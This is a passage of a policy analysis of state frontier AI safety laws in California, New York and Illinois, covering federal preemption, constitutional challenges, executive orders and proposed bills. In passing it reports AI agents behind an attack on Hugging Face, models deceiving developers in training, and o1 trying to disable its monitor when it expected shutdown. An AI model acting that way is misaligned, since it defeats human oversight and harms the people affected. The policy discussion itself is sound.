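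Because the delay in federal broadband funding has so far affected states with and without frontier AI laws, it does not show that the administration has penalized California, New York or Illinois. Pope (2026), in *Federal delays are holding up $21 billion for rural internet projects*, reported on September 1 that states could not spend the money until the administration told them how. Three days later, Neenan (2026), in *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, reported that state officials had mixed feelings about a new policy notice from the federal broadband office, though it isn't clear that the notice mentions AI laws. By late September, senators from both parties were pressing for answers, according to Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026).

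### Federal action against the three laws

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no federal lawsuit against SB 53, and none is known against the RAISE Act or SB 315. There is also no known official finding against any of the three laws. The closest thing to a finding is a February letter to the Commerce Secretary from two House Republicans, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York. According to *Reps. Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy send letter* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026), they raised concerns about the RAISE Act and Colorado's AI law. They asked the department to consider both laws in its evaluation, but the letter has no legal effect.

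The Justice Department's task force has instead challenged a Colorado law. xAI sued the state on April 9, 2026, over its law against algorithmic discrimination, and the department joined the suit two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked enforcement three days after that. WLF counts this as the task force's first win. Because the state had already agreed to a pause and its legislators were moving to replace the law, the case is weak evidence of how a contested suit would end. The December order had also singled out Colorado's law for pushing "ideological bias" into models, a complaint that does not apply to laws about weapons and loss of control.

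Jung points out that the department relied on xAI to bring the Colorado case and would face greater obstacles on its own. The task force may have trouble finding a similar partner for a suit against the frontier laws, because Anthropic supported SB 53 and both Anthropic and OpenAI supported SB 315. A trade group or xAI could sue instead, although xAI has already published a framework under SB 53. The New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027, which would be a natural time for a challenge.

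### The March 2026 recommendations

The December order also directed White House advisers to draft a bill for Congress. They could not propose preempting state laws on child safety, most data center matters, or a state's own use of AI, but the order listed no exception for frontier safety. In March 2026 the White House released its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which asked Congress to "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens."

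The recommendations have no legal force, and Congress had not enacted them by early December. Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* that in June the administration was seeking votes for preemption by offering to support the Kids Online Safety Act, federal age verification and the NO FAKES Act, a bill against unauthorized digital replicas of people. Free speech groups objected to the proposed deal.

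Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, proposed a bill that would displace any conflicting state law. Senators Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, proposed one that would instead task a federal AI center with helping agencies develop voluntary best practices. WLF argues in a commentary that the Young-Cantwell bill could preempt state laws by implication, because federal agencies would occupy the whole field. That seems doubtful, since a court would need some sign that Congress wanted voluntary advice to replace binding state duties.

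### The Great American AI Act

The most detailed proposal is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on June 4, 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) reports that they published it to gather comments before introducing a bill. The draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

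The draft would spare state laws of general applicability and laws on what happens after deployment, including the distribution and use of AI systems. Applied to the three frontier laws, that line would probably cut through the middle of them:

- Safety frameworks and summaries of internal-use risks would be the most likely to fall, because they mainly concern how a company builds, tests and secures its models.
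- Transparency reports might survive, since a developer owes one only when it releases a model. A company could reply that much of the report describes testing during development.
- Incident reports could go either way. An injury caused by a released model looks like a matter of use, but a model that deceives its developer during training does not.

California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack would have a good chance of surviving federal preemption, because it relies on general laws about unfair business practices and public nuisance. Anthropic has argued that any preemption should be "construed narrowly, with ambiguity resolved in favor of preserving state authority." Under that rule, the states would probably keep their requirements for transparency reports and at least some incident reports.

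A House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue," and its co-chair Valerie Foushee opposed any preemption of state laws. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI," according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

On July 23, Obernolte and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with Trahan among the cosponsors. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft. It would require model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size. Its sponsors want uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork, according to Ripon Advance's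 *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its success in doing so would depend on how clearly the final text displaced state law.

Neither proposal had become law by early December. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That same week, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI but had no quick path to a law, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump still opposed regulation.

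Bills that Congress hasn't passed by the end of its term in early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) argues that the patchwork of state laws will probably continue but that a federal standard has become possible. A Democratic Congress is unlikely to preempt state laws without imposing substantial federal duties, and Trump could veto a bill that contained them.

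### The Commerce Clause argument

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have long inferred that states may not unduly interfere with that commerce even when Congress has not acted, a doctrine known as the dormant Commerce Clause. The December order directs the Justice Department to use this doctrine against state AI laws. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, published by Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argues for applying it to recent state proposals. The firm invests in AI companies and helped fund the campaign against the RAISE Act.

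The leading case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs bred in very cramped conditions, wherever the farm was. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so the law mostly affected farms elsewhere. The producers argued that this out-of-state effect alone made the law invalid. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument, reasoning that many ordinary state laws affect business in other states.

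After *Ross*, a challenger has two main arguments. The first is that the law discriminates against businesses from other states, and courts nearly always strike down laws that do. The second is that the law fails the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a court strikes down a nondiscriminatory law only if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits."

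The frontier laws mostly avoid discriminating against out-of-state developers, because a developer's duties don't depend on where it has its headquarters. New York's exemption for its own universities discriminates on its face, but a court could remove or widen the exemption without changing the rest of the act.

Under the *Pike* test, challengers can point out that a safety framework governs a company's decisions everywhere. A developer can't easily follow one set of safety procedures for a model it sells in Chicago and another for the same model in Dallas. Challengers can also argue that preventing a catastrophe is a national benefit rather than a local one, and that paperwork may not prevent one.

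The states' best answer is that a company can obey all three laws by following the strictest rule on each point. For example, a developer that reports an incident within 72 hours will also meet California's 15-day deadline. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), by contrast, the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law requiring curved mudguards on trucks because a truck crossing into Arkansas, which required straight ones, could not comply with both states' laws.

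The cost of compliance is also modest. The pork producers claimed that California's rule would raise farmers' production costs by about 9 percent, and they still lost. For an AI company with yearly costs of $500 million, a 9 percent increase would be $45 million, and a framework, some reports and an annual audit should cost far less. As for benefits, states have long protected their residents from deadly accidents, even when the precautions also helped people elsewhere.

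*Ross* is a less secure precedent than its outcome suggests. The justices disagreed about the *Pike* test, and five of the nine thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. Justice Barrett, one of the five, still voted against the producers because she thought courts could not weigh economic costs against a moral interest in animal welfare. Her reasoning might not help a state defending a law meant to prevent deaths, because courts routinely weigh preventing deaths against economic costs. Morrison Foerster notes that courts have used the doctrine against strict health and safety laws, but is uncertain how many AI laws it could invalidate. A challenge to the frontier laws would probably fail under the present doctrine, though a judge could reasonably let one go to trial.

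### The First Amendment argument

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. A compelled-speech challenge fits the frontier laws better, since most of their duties require developers to put information in writing. The December order directs the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may compel developers to "disclose or report information" in violation of the Constitution.

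How closely a court examines the laws will depend on the kind of speech they require. In *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that made anti-abortion pregnancy centers post notices about state-funded services, including abortion. The Court treated the notices as content-based compelled speech. To uphold a law that requires such speech, courts normally apply strict scrutiny, a test few laws pass, in which the state must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

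A much easier test for a state to meet comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), which concerned lawyers' advertisements. A state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the rule is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome. The case was about preventing deception, but several courts have extended the test to health and safety. The argument over the frontier laws is therefore largely about whether the required disclosures are factual and uncontroversial.

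Two 2024 rulings by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, favor challengers. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court ruled against a requirement that social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it ruled against a requirement that online businesses assess and report the risks their products pose to children. In both cases the court thought the state was making companies give opinions on contested questions. A developer could make the same argument against a duty to describe when a model's abilities would pose a catastrophic risk, since experts disagree sharply about that.

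California can answer that the laws in the two Ninth Circuit cases concerned speech that users might see, while SB 53 concerns a product that might help someone make a nerve agent. States and the federal government have long required manufacturers to report dangers in their products. California can also point out that SB 53 lets a developer choose its own thresholds and wording, but this point is weaker than it looks because the companies in those cases would also have written their own reports.

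Some of the duties are more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than others. Incident reporting is the safest, because the reports mostly concern facts and go to an agency in confidence, much like a drug company's reports of side effects. The ban on misleading statements is also fairly safe when it applies to a company's claims about its products, since the First Amendment doesn't protect commercial deception. The duty to comply with a framework regulates conduct rather than speech. The most vulnerable duties are those to publish summaries of catastrophic risk and to include thresholds and justifications in the framework. If a court struck down the duty to publish a framework, states might have little left to enforce under the duty to comply with it.

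The Ninth Circuit's rulings bind federal courts in California but not in New York or Illinois, so courts could strike down a duty in one state and uphold the same duty in another. Legislators dropped limits on releasing models and kept disclosure duties, which were easier to pass. But a duty to publish an opinion on risk would raise more questions about compelled speech than a rule on conduct, such as a requirement to secure model weights.

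### Following a federal rule instead

All three laws let a developer follow an equivalent federal rule, if the federal government adopts one, in place of some or all of its state duties.

| | California and New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| What a federal rule can replace | Incident reporting | The duties of the whole act |
| Main condition | The state accepts the federal rule as at least equivalent | The federal rule must also require audits |
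| What the developer must still do for the state | Publish frameworks and transparency reports, and send summaries of internal-use risks | Little, if the federal rule covers everything |

California lets a developer avoid filing separate state and federal reports if the Office of Emergency Services has designated the federal rule and the developer then declares that it intends to follow it. A developer that breaks the federal rule also violates the state act, so the state keeps its enforcement power, which preemption would take away.

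If Congress required incident reports within 10 days and left state laws in place, California could accept the federal report in place of its own, which is due within 15 days, but New York probably could not, because its deadline is 72 hours. A company would then have to report to New York within 72 hours and to the federal government within 10 days.

Illinois has the strictest of the three laws, but it also gives developers the broadest option to comply with a federal law instead. A bill like the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent audits, might qualify as a substitute, but a federal law modeled on California's SB 53 would not, because it would not require an audit.

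No federal rule appears to qualify in any of the three states yet. The federal testing that followed Anthropic's Mythos model would be a poor substitute because it is voluntary.

### The patchwork debate

Trump wrote in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes. Obernolte, Evans and Langworthy agree that national rules should replace differing state laws, as do Andreessen Horowitz and many of the trade groups that lobbied against the state bills. OpenAI also wants a national standard, but has supported state laws as a step toward one.

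Supporters of federal preemption argue that complying with fifty sets of rules would take companies time and money, and that small firms can least afford the lawyers. They also argue that a model trained in one state reaches users in all of them, so California's legislature in effect sets rules for people who can't vote in its elections. Finally, they point out that the federal government has classified intelligence about weapons and foreign hackers that a state emergency agency lacks. This last argument is the most persuasive for frontier AI, because some of the listed risks are matters of national security.

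The argument about cost is stronger for state AI laws in general than for these three. Only about half a dozen companies are subject to all the duties, and all of them can afford lawyers. The three laws are also nearly the same, although differences between states could grow if others passed their own laws or California passed its stronger bills.

Foushee, Wiener and the governors who signed the laws are among those who want states to act first. They argue mainly that the alternative to state law has so far been no law. Congress has debated preemption since 2025 without enacting any duties for frontier developers. States can also test ideas on a smaller scale. CSIS calls them "laboratories of democracy" and suggests that their experience could provide a blueprint for a federal law. The FRONTIER Act supports that view, since its requirements for audits, incident reports and risk frameworks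 closely resemble those Illinois had enacted two weeks earlier.

Even Jung, who favors federal preemption, concludes that Congress is gridlocked and that states "remain in the driver's seat."

Many people on both sides of the debate over state AI laws would accept a strong federal law, but they disagree about what should happen until one exists and whether states could add to it afterward. Congress often sets a minimum standard and lets states go further, as it has done with the minimum wage. Doing the same for AI would protect people in states with no law of their own, but companies would still face different rules in different states.

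A temporary ban on state laws is riskier for AI than for most industries. If Congress preempted state laws from March 2027 to March 2030, the computation used to train the largest models would grow about 125-fold at the recent rate of about fivefold a year. States would be unable to respond to those models' new capabilities, so the federal duties would have to be adequate from the start or Congress would have to update them quickly. A national rule at least as strong as the Illinois act would be better than three separate state laws, but preemption without such a rule would leave the public with less protection than it has now.

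## How the rules can be updated

A state can change its frontier AI rules through recommendations to the legislature, agency rules, an executive order or a new statute. These routes differ in speed and in whether they can bind a private company.

| Route | Who decides | Usual time | New duties for developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly recommendations (California) | Department of Technology advises; the legislature decides | First due by January 1, 2027, then months of lawmaking | No |
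| Agency rules (New York) | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Several months to a year; immediate in an emergency | Yes, within the limits of the RAISE Act |
| Executive order | Governor | A day | Rarely, unless the governor has declared an emergency |
| New statute | Legislature and governor | About a year; faster with a two-thirds vote | Yes |

California has no real equivalent of New York's rulemaking. According to MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again*, SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) make rules that accept federal reporting requirements in place of the state's own, but the Department of Technology can't make rules about which developers the law covers.

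### California's yearly review

By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must review who and what the law covers and recommend any changes to the legislature. The review concerns the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The definitions should reflect current technology, research and widely accepted standards. They should also continue to cover models and developers at the frontier, as well as "well-resourced" developers. Goodwin lists what the department must consider:

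- similar thresholds in international standards or in federal law and guidance;
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies;
- how well a person can determine whether the law covers them, preferably before training starts;
- how complicated that determination is;
- whether outsiders can verify it.

These criteria favor keeping some kind of compute threshold over switching to a test of dangerous abilities, which a developer can't run until it has built the model.

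The criteria give less guidance on where to set the threshold. Matching the European Union's figure of 10^25 operations would mean lowering California's to a tenth of its present level, but following the instruction to cover models at the frontier could mean raising it. If the threshold grew about fivefold a year, in line with the largest training runs, it would rise from 10^26 in September 2025, when Newsom signed the law, to 5 × 10^26 a year later, about the compute used to train Grok 4, and to 2.5 × 10^27 by September 2027.

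Lowering the threshold, or at least leaving it alone, seems better than raising it. As training methods improve, a rising threshold would miss more of the models that legislators were worried about. A lower one would add little burden for small companies, since the revenue test already exempts them from the heavier duties.

The revenue test may need more work than the compute test, because it misses well-funded laboratories with few sales. The department could recommend counting money raised from investors, or spending on computing, as New York's original bill did. Spending is harder for outsiders to verify than the revenue of a listed company, so the department would have to weigh verifiability against another of its criteria.

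The review covers only those three definitions, not "critical safety incident" or "catastrophic risk," which caused problems after the Hugging Face attack. California's yearly incident summary, unlike those in New York and Illinois, doesn't have to recommend changes to the law. The state therefore had no routine way to reconsider its incident definition, and Newsom eventually started that work by executive order.

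### New York's power to write rules

The RAISE Act gives its new office a general power to write rules. A valid rule has the force of law, so the office can give developers new instructions without going back to the legislature.

Under New York's general procedure, an agency publishes a proposed rule and takes public comments for at least 60 days before adopting it. If public health, safety or welfare requires immediate action, the agency can adopt an emergency rule that takes effect on filing and lasts up to 90 days. The Department of Financial Services proposed its cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers in September 2016, and they were in force by March 2017, but a major update took a year from formal proposal to adoption in November 2023.

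Rules would be most useful where the act is vague. The office could specify what it means to describe safeguards "in detail," or what an incident report must contain beyond a short statement. It could also settle whether the computation used to generate attempts during reinforcement learning counts toward the 10^26 threshold.

The office probably can't change the thresholds, because the legislature wrote them into the statute. It also couldn't easily restore what Governor Hochul's rewrite took out, such as the ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk or the duty to report a theft of weights before anyone is hurt. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a state agency's limits on indoor smoking, partly because the agency had settled a policy question on which legislators had repeatedly failed to agree. A developer could make a similar argument against a rule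 that revived a rejected part of the RAISE Act.

It is unclear whether the office has proposed any rules under the act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

### Executive Order N-9-26

Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26 on September 18, 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. In the order, he also cited apparent attempts to use AI products to create biological weapons, and calls from company leaders to slow development. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that a researcher also caused alarm that month by resigning from Anthropic with a warning that the technology could "kill all humans," and that former colleagues agreed.

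The order gives nearly all the work to the Government Operations Agency. By May 1, 2027, the agency must publish the criteria for independent verification organizations (IVOs), the outside evaluators that SB 813 created. By December 1, 2027, it must set up the registry of AI auditors under AB 1405. The most urgent task was a set of recommendations, due on November 16, 2026, which the agency had to develop with national experts and in consultation with Cal OES. These had to address whether at least four changes to state law were technically feasible and likely to work:

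- requiring large frontier developers to have IVOs onsite in their labs for periodic audits and evaluations;
- requiring independent verification of safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an IVO verifying on an ongoing basis that it works;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of loss-of-control incidents.

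The order does less than some accounts suggest. According to the summary of Kuang's article, Newsom ordered agencies to develop safety regulations, though on these four subjects he asked only for advice. *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (Governor of California, 2026) mentions a proposal for independent third parties to write companies' safety plans. The order, however, refers only to verifying documents that companies file, which would leave developers free to choose their own thresholds.

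"Kill switch" is also a loose term, and the order doesn't define it. The shutdown duty in the vetoed SB 1047 covered only copies under the developer's control. Shutting down a model on a company's own servers mostly means stopping the programs and cutting off their access to chips. It is much harder to stop copies that other people have downloaded, or an agent that has gained access to computers elsewhere.

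A kill switch would also have to come with better monitoring, because it is useful only if somebody notices the problem. Hugging Face had already stopped the July attack by the time OpenAI realized that its agents were responsible, so a working kill switch at OpenAI would probably not have helped. Regular checks by an outside evaluator could help if they included drills in which the company had to detect a misbehaving model as well as shut it down.

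### What an order can require of companies

A governor can tell state agencies what to do, but usually needs a statute to impose a duty on a private company. N-9-26 stays within that limit. For example, it speeds up the registry of auditors but not the ban on unregistered auditors, because the legislature set the ban's start date. OpenAI and Anthropic had no new legal duties on September 19.

The state has more influence as a customer. In a March order on AI purchasing, the Governor of California (2026) told the Government Operations Agency to recommend changes to the rules on which contractors the state can use, with the aim of avoiding entities that courts have found unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. A governor could seek similar conditions on AI safety, such as proof of an independent audit. But a company could avoid them by giving up its state contracts, which a laboratory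 that keeps its best model in-house might be willing to do.

The main exception is an emergency. Under the California Emergency Services Act, a governor who has proclaimed a state of emergency can issue orders with the force of law. Newsom used this power for the stay-at-home order of March 2020, and in 2021 a state appeals court upheld the power to issue binding orders under the act. The act lists cyberterrorism as an example of an emergency, so a governor might try to order a developer to shut down a model during a severe attack. Such an order would be legally untested, and N-9-26 doesn't proclaim an emergency.

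Orders are also easy to undo. Xavier Becerra, who won the November 2026 election for governor, can cancel N-9-26 or change its deadlines after taking office in January. Both remaining deadlines fall in his term.

### The November recommendations

The California governor's office released the recommendations on November 18 and summarized them in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The outside advisers were Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, Rob Reich of Stanford University, Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study, and Jason Goldman, a former White House digital officer.

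The recommendations go further than the September order by proposing that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and have the power to cap recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. They also call for independent testing during training, development and deployment, and for wider incident reporting.

Standards set by the state would fill what may be the largest gap in SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out in 2025 that the law would let a company say in effect that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it thinks they are unimportant. A minimum standard would rule that out, but it would also require the state to settle questions that companies and researchers have not settled, including what test score makes a model too dangerous to release. The summary doesn't explain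 how the state would do this, or whether "all AI companies" includes small ones that have never trained a frontier model.

Companies would need independently verified plans for turning off their own models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. This power would be considerably stronger than the duty in SB 1047, which mainly concerned a developer's ability to shut down its own model. A mistaken order could do real damage if hospitals or businesses depended on the model, so a statute would need to define an emergency and let the company appeal quickly to a court.

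Newsom's AI safety recommendations are not law. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that safety advocates supported them and that Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

### The December bills

California legislators introduced more than a dozen AI bills when their new session opened on December 7, 2026, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). Several would make the November recommendations binding. The table covers the bills most relevant to SB 53.

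| Proposal | What it would do | Gap in SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1 (ASSURE Act), Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan | Require developers to address severe threats before using or releasing a model; assign evaluators to large developers; allow emergency orders to suspend a model | No minimum level of safety, no outside check, no power to stop a model |
| SB 27 (Keeping Human Control of AI Act), Senator Becker | Require monthly reports on computing; allow limits on AI research and on internal use | Little information about AI research inside companies, and no control over it |
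| Senator McNerney's bill on self-improvement | Pause the development of self-improving AI for a time | No limit on what a company may develop |
| Senator McNerney's bill on oversight | Require continuous oversight by outside evaluators | No outside check; using an IVO is voluntary under SB 813 |
| Bill on criminal liability | Make developers criminally liable if their models escape human control | Only civil penalties, and none for a loss of control as such |

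AB 1 is the broadest. Newsweek reports that it would also strengthen protections for whistleblowers, and that Cal OES would issue the emergency orders. The state would assign the evaluators, so they would have less reason to be lenient than Illinois's auditors, whom the developers choose. The bill would also apply before a company uses a model internally, while SB 53's transparency report is due only on release.

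*California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* (White) describes further proposals to add transparency and reporting requirements to SB 53 and to address developers' liability. The proposals could include a wider definition of a critical safety incident, which the experts were asked to consider under N-9-26. Other bills in the package, such as AB 11 on the sale of sensitive personal data, have little to do with frontier safety.

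### Limits on self-improving AI

SB 27 would require developers to report how they divide their computing resources among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. Independent evaluators would verify the reports. Cal OES could then limit the computing that goes to frontier research, require a minimum share for reducing risks, and delay the internal use of models that automate AI research. It would first have to make certain findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, an AI-assisted summary.

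Accounts differ on whether the limits would apply automatically. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a cap and a waiting period that companies "would face," and says Cal OES would adjust both every quarter. Newsweek describes powers that Cal OES could choose to use. The difference matters because an agency that has to make findings first might hesitate or spend months defending them in court. Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest but did not name them.

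A cap on the share of computing would also slow research less than it might seem to, because the amount allowed grows with a company's hardware. Suppose the state limits self-improvement work to 20 percent of a company's chips. A company with one million chips could use 200,000 for that work. If it doubled its stock to two million, it could use 400,000 and still comply fully, so its research could grow as fast as its hardware. Cal OES could lower the percentage each quarter, or limit the number of operations instead.

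McNerney's pause is simpler, but its scope depends on what counts as self-improvement. The governor's office defines recursive self-improvement as a model designing its successor "without human input." A company could stay outside that definition by having an engineer approve each step, even if the model did nearly all the work. *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (Focal News, 2026) describes SB 27 as aimed at the wider practice of using AI to train new AI models. A ban on that whole practice could cover ordinary work such as using a model to grade training examples. Legislators would need a definition between these two, perhaps based on how much of the research a model does or how long it works without review.

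With these powers, Cal OES would go from collecting reports to deciding how quickly some of the world's richest companies can do research. It would need staff who could tell whether a company had classified its computing honestly. Focal News reported that the cost of independent evaluation had not yet been determined.

### How soon could the bills take effect?

Political support is stronger than it was for SB 1047. Attorney General Bonta is sponsoring both AB 1 and SB 27 with the advocacy groups Encode and the Secure AI Project, and Becerra has expressed support for new AI safety measures. But Newsweek notes that the three-year preemption in the draft Great American AI Act could conflict with some of California's proposed rules on testing and controlling development. AB 1 and SB 27 would be more vulnerable to preemption than SB 53 because they regulate development more directly.

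California's constitution normally bars committees from acting on a bill until the 31st day after its introduction, which for these bills is January 7, 2027. On the usual schedule, the legislature would finish in September, the governor would sign or veto the bills by about mid-October, and new laws would take effect on January 1, 2028. An urgency bill takes effect as soon as the governor signs it but needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Kuang reported that Newsom also raised the possibility of a special session in September. Laws from a special session take effect on the 91st day after it ends, so if one ended in February 2027, its laws could impose binding duties by May.

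The bills may look very different by then, as SB 53 did after its late amendments.

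## Whether a law can come before the capabilities it addresses

A legislature that regulates frontier AI early has to guess which dangers will matter, and may guess wrong. If it waits until a danger is clear, it may act too late to prevent harm. In early 2025 an international panel of 96 experts led by Yoshua Bengio called this the "evidence dilemma." The panel warned that early measures "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary," but that if a government waits and AI's abilities jump suddenly, it could have no way to reduce the risk.

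A legislature can also address a real danger while neglecting others that matter as much. In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, Howell (2026) argues that managing risks in the industries that use AI is as important as managing those of frontier models, and that developers can't do it alone. This is a fair warning against relying on frontier laws for everything, but rules for hospitals or banks would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which began inside a developer's own test.

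### The California Report's answer

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics how the state should handle this problem. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued that legislators have more evidence than they may think, and that the first rules should produce more of it. They did not endorse or oppose any bill.

The report says legislators can use evidence other than past harm, such as simulations, the history of other technologies, and tests in which researchers try to make a model misbehave. Similarly, people can predict that a nuclear weapon would cause great damage without watching one explode. In 5 percent of cases in one test, OpenAI's o1 model tried to disable a mechanism that monitored it, after researchers had led it to believe that it would be shut down. The report says such results probably don't demonstrate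 an immediate risk, but they gave the state a warning before anyone was hurt.

The authors also want policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. SB 53 similarly excludes harm from information that anyone could find elsewhere.

Even so, the evidence on the gravest risks was incomplete, and much of it was inside the companies. In a 2024 index of 14 major developers, the average score for openness was 47 percent on risks, 31 percent on measures to reduce those risks, and 15 percent on the effects of models after release. The report recommends an approach it calls "trust but verify." The state trusts developers to assess their own models, because developers know the most about them, but requires them to disclose what they do and what they find. Outside evaluators and whistleblowers provide a check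 on those claims. After a model's release, incident reports reveal problems that the tests missed. Legislators can use this information to decide whether they need stricter rules, and for what.

SB 53 follows the first half of this approach more closely than the second. It requires disclosure and protects some whistleblowers, but legislators removed the independent audit requirement before passing the bill. The report warns that transparency is "often insufficient" without some means of verification.

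### Lessons from earlier technologies

Bommasani and colleagues support their argument with three main historical cases. The first is the internet, which was designed for a small community of users who trusted each other. Researchers were already writing about weak computer security in the 1970s. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a self-copying program meant to count the machines on the network. He couldn't stop it, and within a day it had compromised 5 to 10 percent of those machines. A court convicted him, but the weaknesses remained and became much harder to fix once businesses had built on the original design.

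Tobacco companies had good evidence that smoking was harmful and hid it. Studies in the 1950s and the companies' own research linked smoking to lung cancer, but in public the companies stressed uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health." Weaker federal regulation also overrode stronger state efforts. In 1998, the companies settled with state attorneys general for at least $200 billion over 25 years.

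Similarly, oil companies studied climate change from the 1960s to the 1980s and made largely accurate predictions of global warming while publicly casting doubt on them. Bommasani and colleagues think independent assessment could have given governments that evidence sooner. They also argue that a forecast can justify action before anyone has measured the full harm, citing the Stern Review, a study for the British government that put the cost of cutting emissions at about 1 percent of global output a year and the cost of inaction at 5 to 20 percent.

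The report briefly gives three more examples of successful regulation. Regulators reassess pesticides as the science changes and can grant emergency exemptions to farmers. Building codes are very detailed, yet builders still put up houses every day. Seat belts save thousands of lives a year without making cars less useful. But Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, nine years before the federal government required seat belts in new cars, and the report concedes that there is only a fraction of that time to act on AI.

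These cases are better evidence for disclosure than for early regulation in general. The tobacco and oil companies knew about a danger and concealed it, so a duty to publish their research could have helped a great deal. A frontier developer may not know what its model can do, and so may have no clear finding to disclose. Anthropic, for example, has admitted that its quick biology tests could no longer show whether the risk was low or high. The report also includes no case in which a government acted early against a danger that never appeared, so it can't show how often early action is wasted. The internet is the closest parallel, because engineers had warnings but no proof, and delay made the problem harder to fix.

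### Three meanings of "before"

A law can come before a capability in three senses. The legislature may have enacted it, its duties may be in force, or officials may be able to use it to stop something dangerous. California's law was enacted in September 2025 and took effect three months later. None of the three state laws can come first in the third sense, because none lets a state agency approve or stop a release.

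The laws require a large developer to have a safety framework, with thresholds, tests and safeguards, in place before any particular model becomes dangerous. But the developer itself carries out the framework and decides whether its model has crossed a threshold.

Suppose a developer finds on March 1 that an unreleased model could help a novice make a pathogen. The company's framework requires a filter, which engineers finish on March 12. The company releases the model on March 15, the day its transparency report is due. Unless the state had already heard from a whistleblower or received a summary of internal-use risks, officials would learn about the danger when the public did. They could not order the company to withdraw the model even if they thought the filter was too weak.

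The Attorney General might have a better chance of stopping a release in court. If the office learned in time that a release would break the company's own framework, it could ask a judge to block the release under California's general law on unfair business practices. No one appears to have tried this, and the request would fail if the framework permitted the release.

### The laws and the companies' own thresholds

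The table gives a rough test of whether the laws were early by comparing their dates with four announcements from developers that a model had reached one of the company's thresholds. The entry for Anthropic's Mythos marks a reported ability, and the other three mark decisions under a company's own safety policy.

| Announcement | Date | SB 53 signed | SB 53 in force | New York and Illinois laws in force |
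|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic adds stronger weapons safeguards to Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 4 months later | 7 months later | 19 months later |
| OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as "high" capability in biology and chemistry | July 2025 | 2 months later | 5 months later | 17 months later |
| OpenAI rates GPT-5.3-Codex "high" for cybersecurity | February 2026 | 4 months earlier | 5 weeks earlier | 11 months later |
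| Anthropic releases Mythos to a restricted group | April 2026 | 6 months earlier | 3 months earlier | 9 months later |

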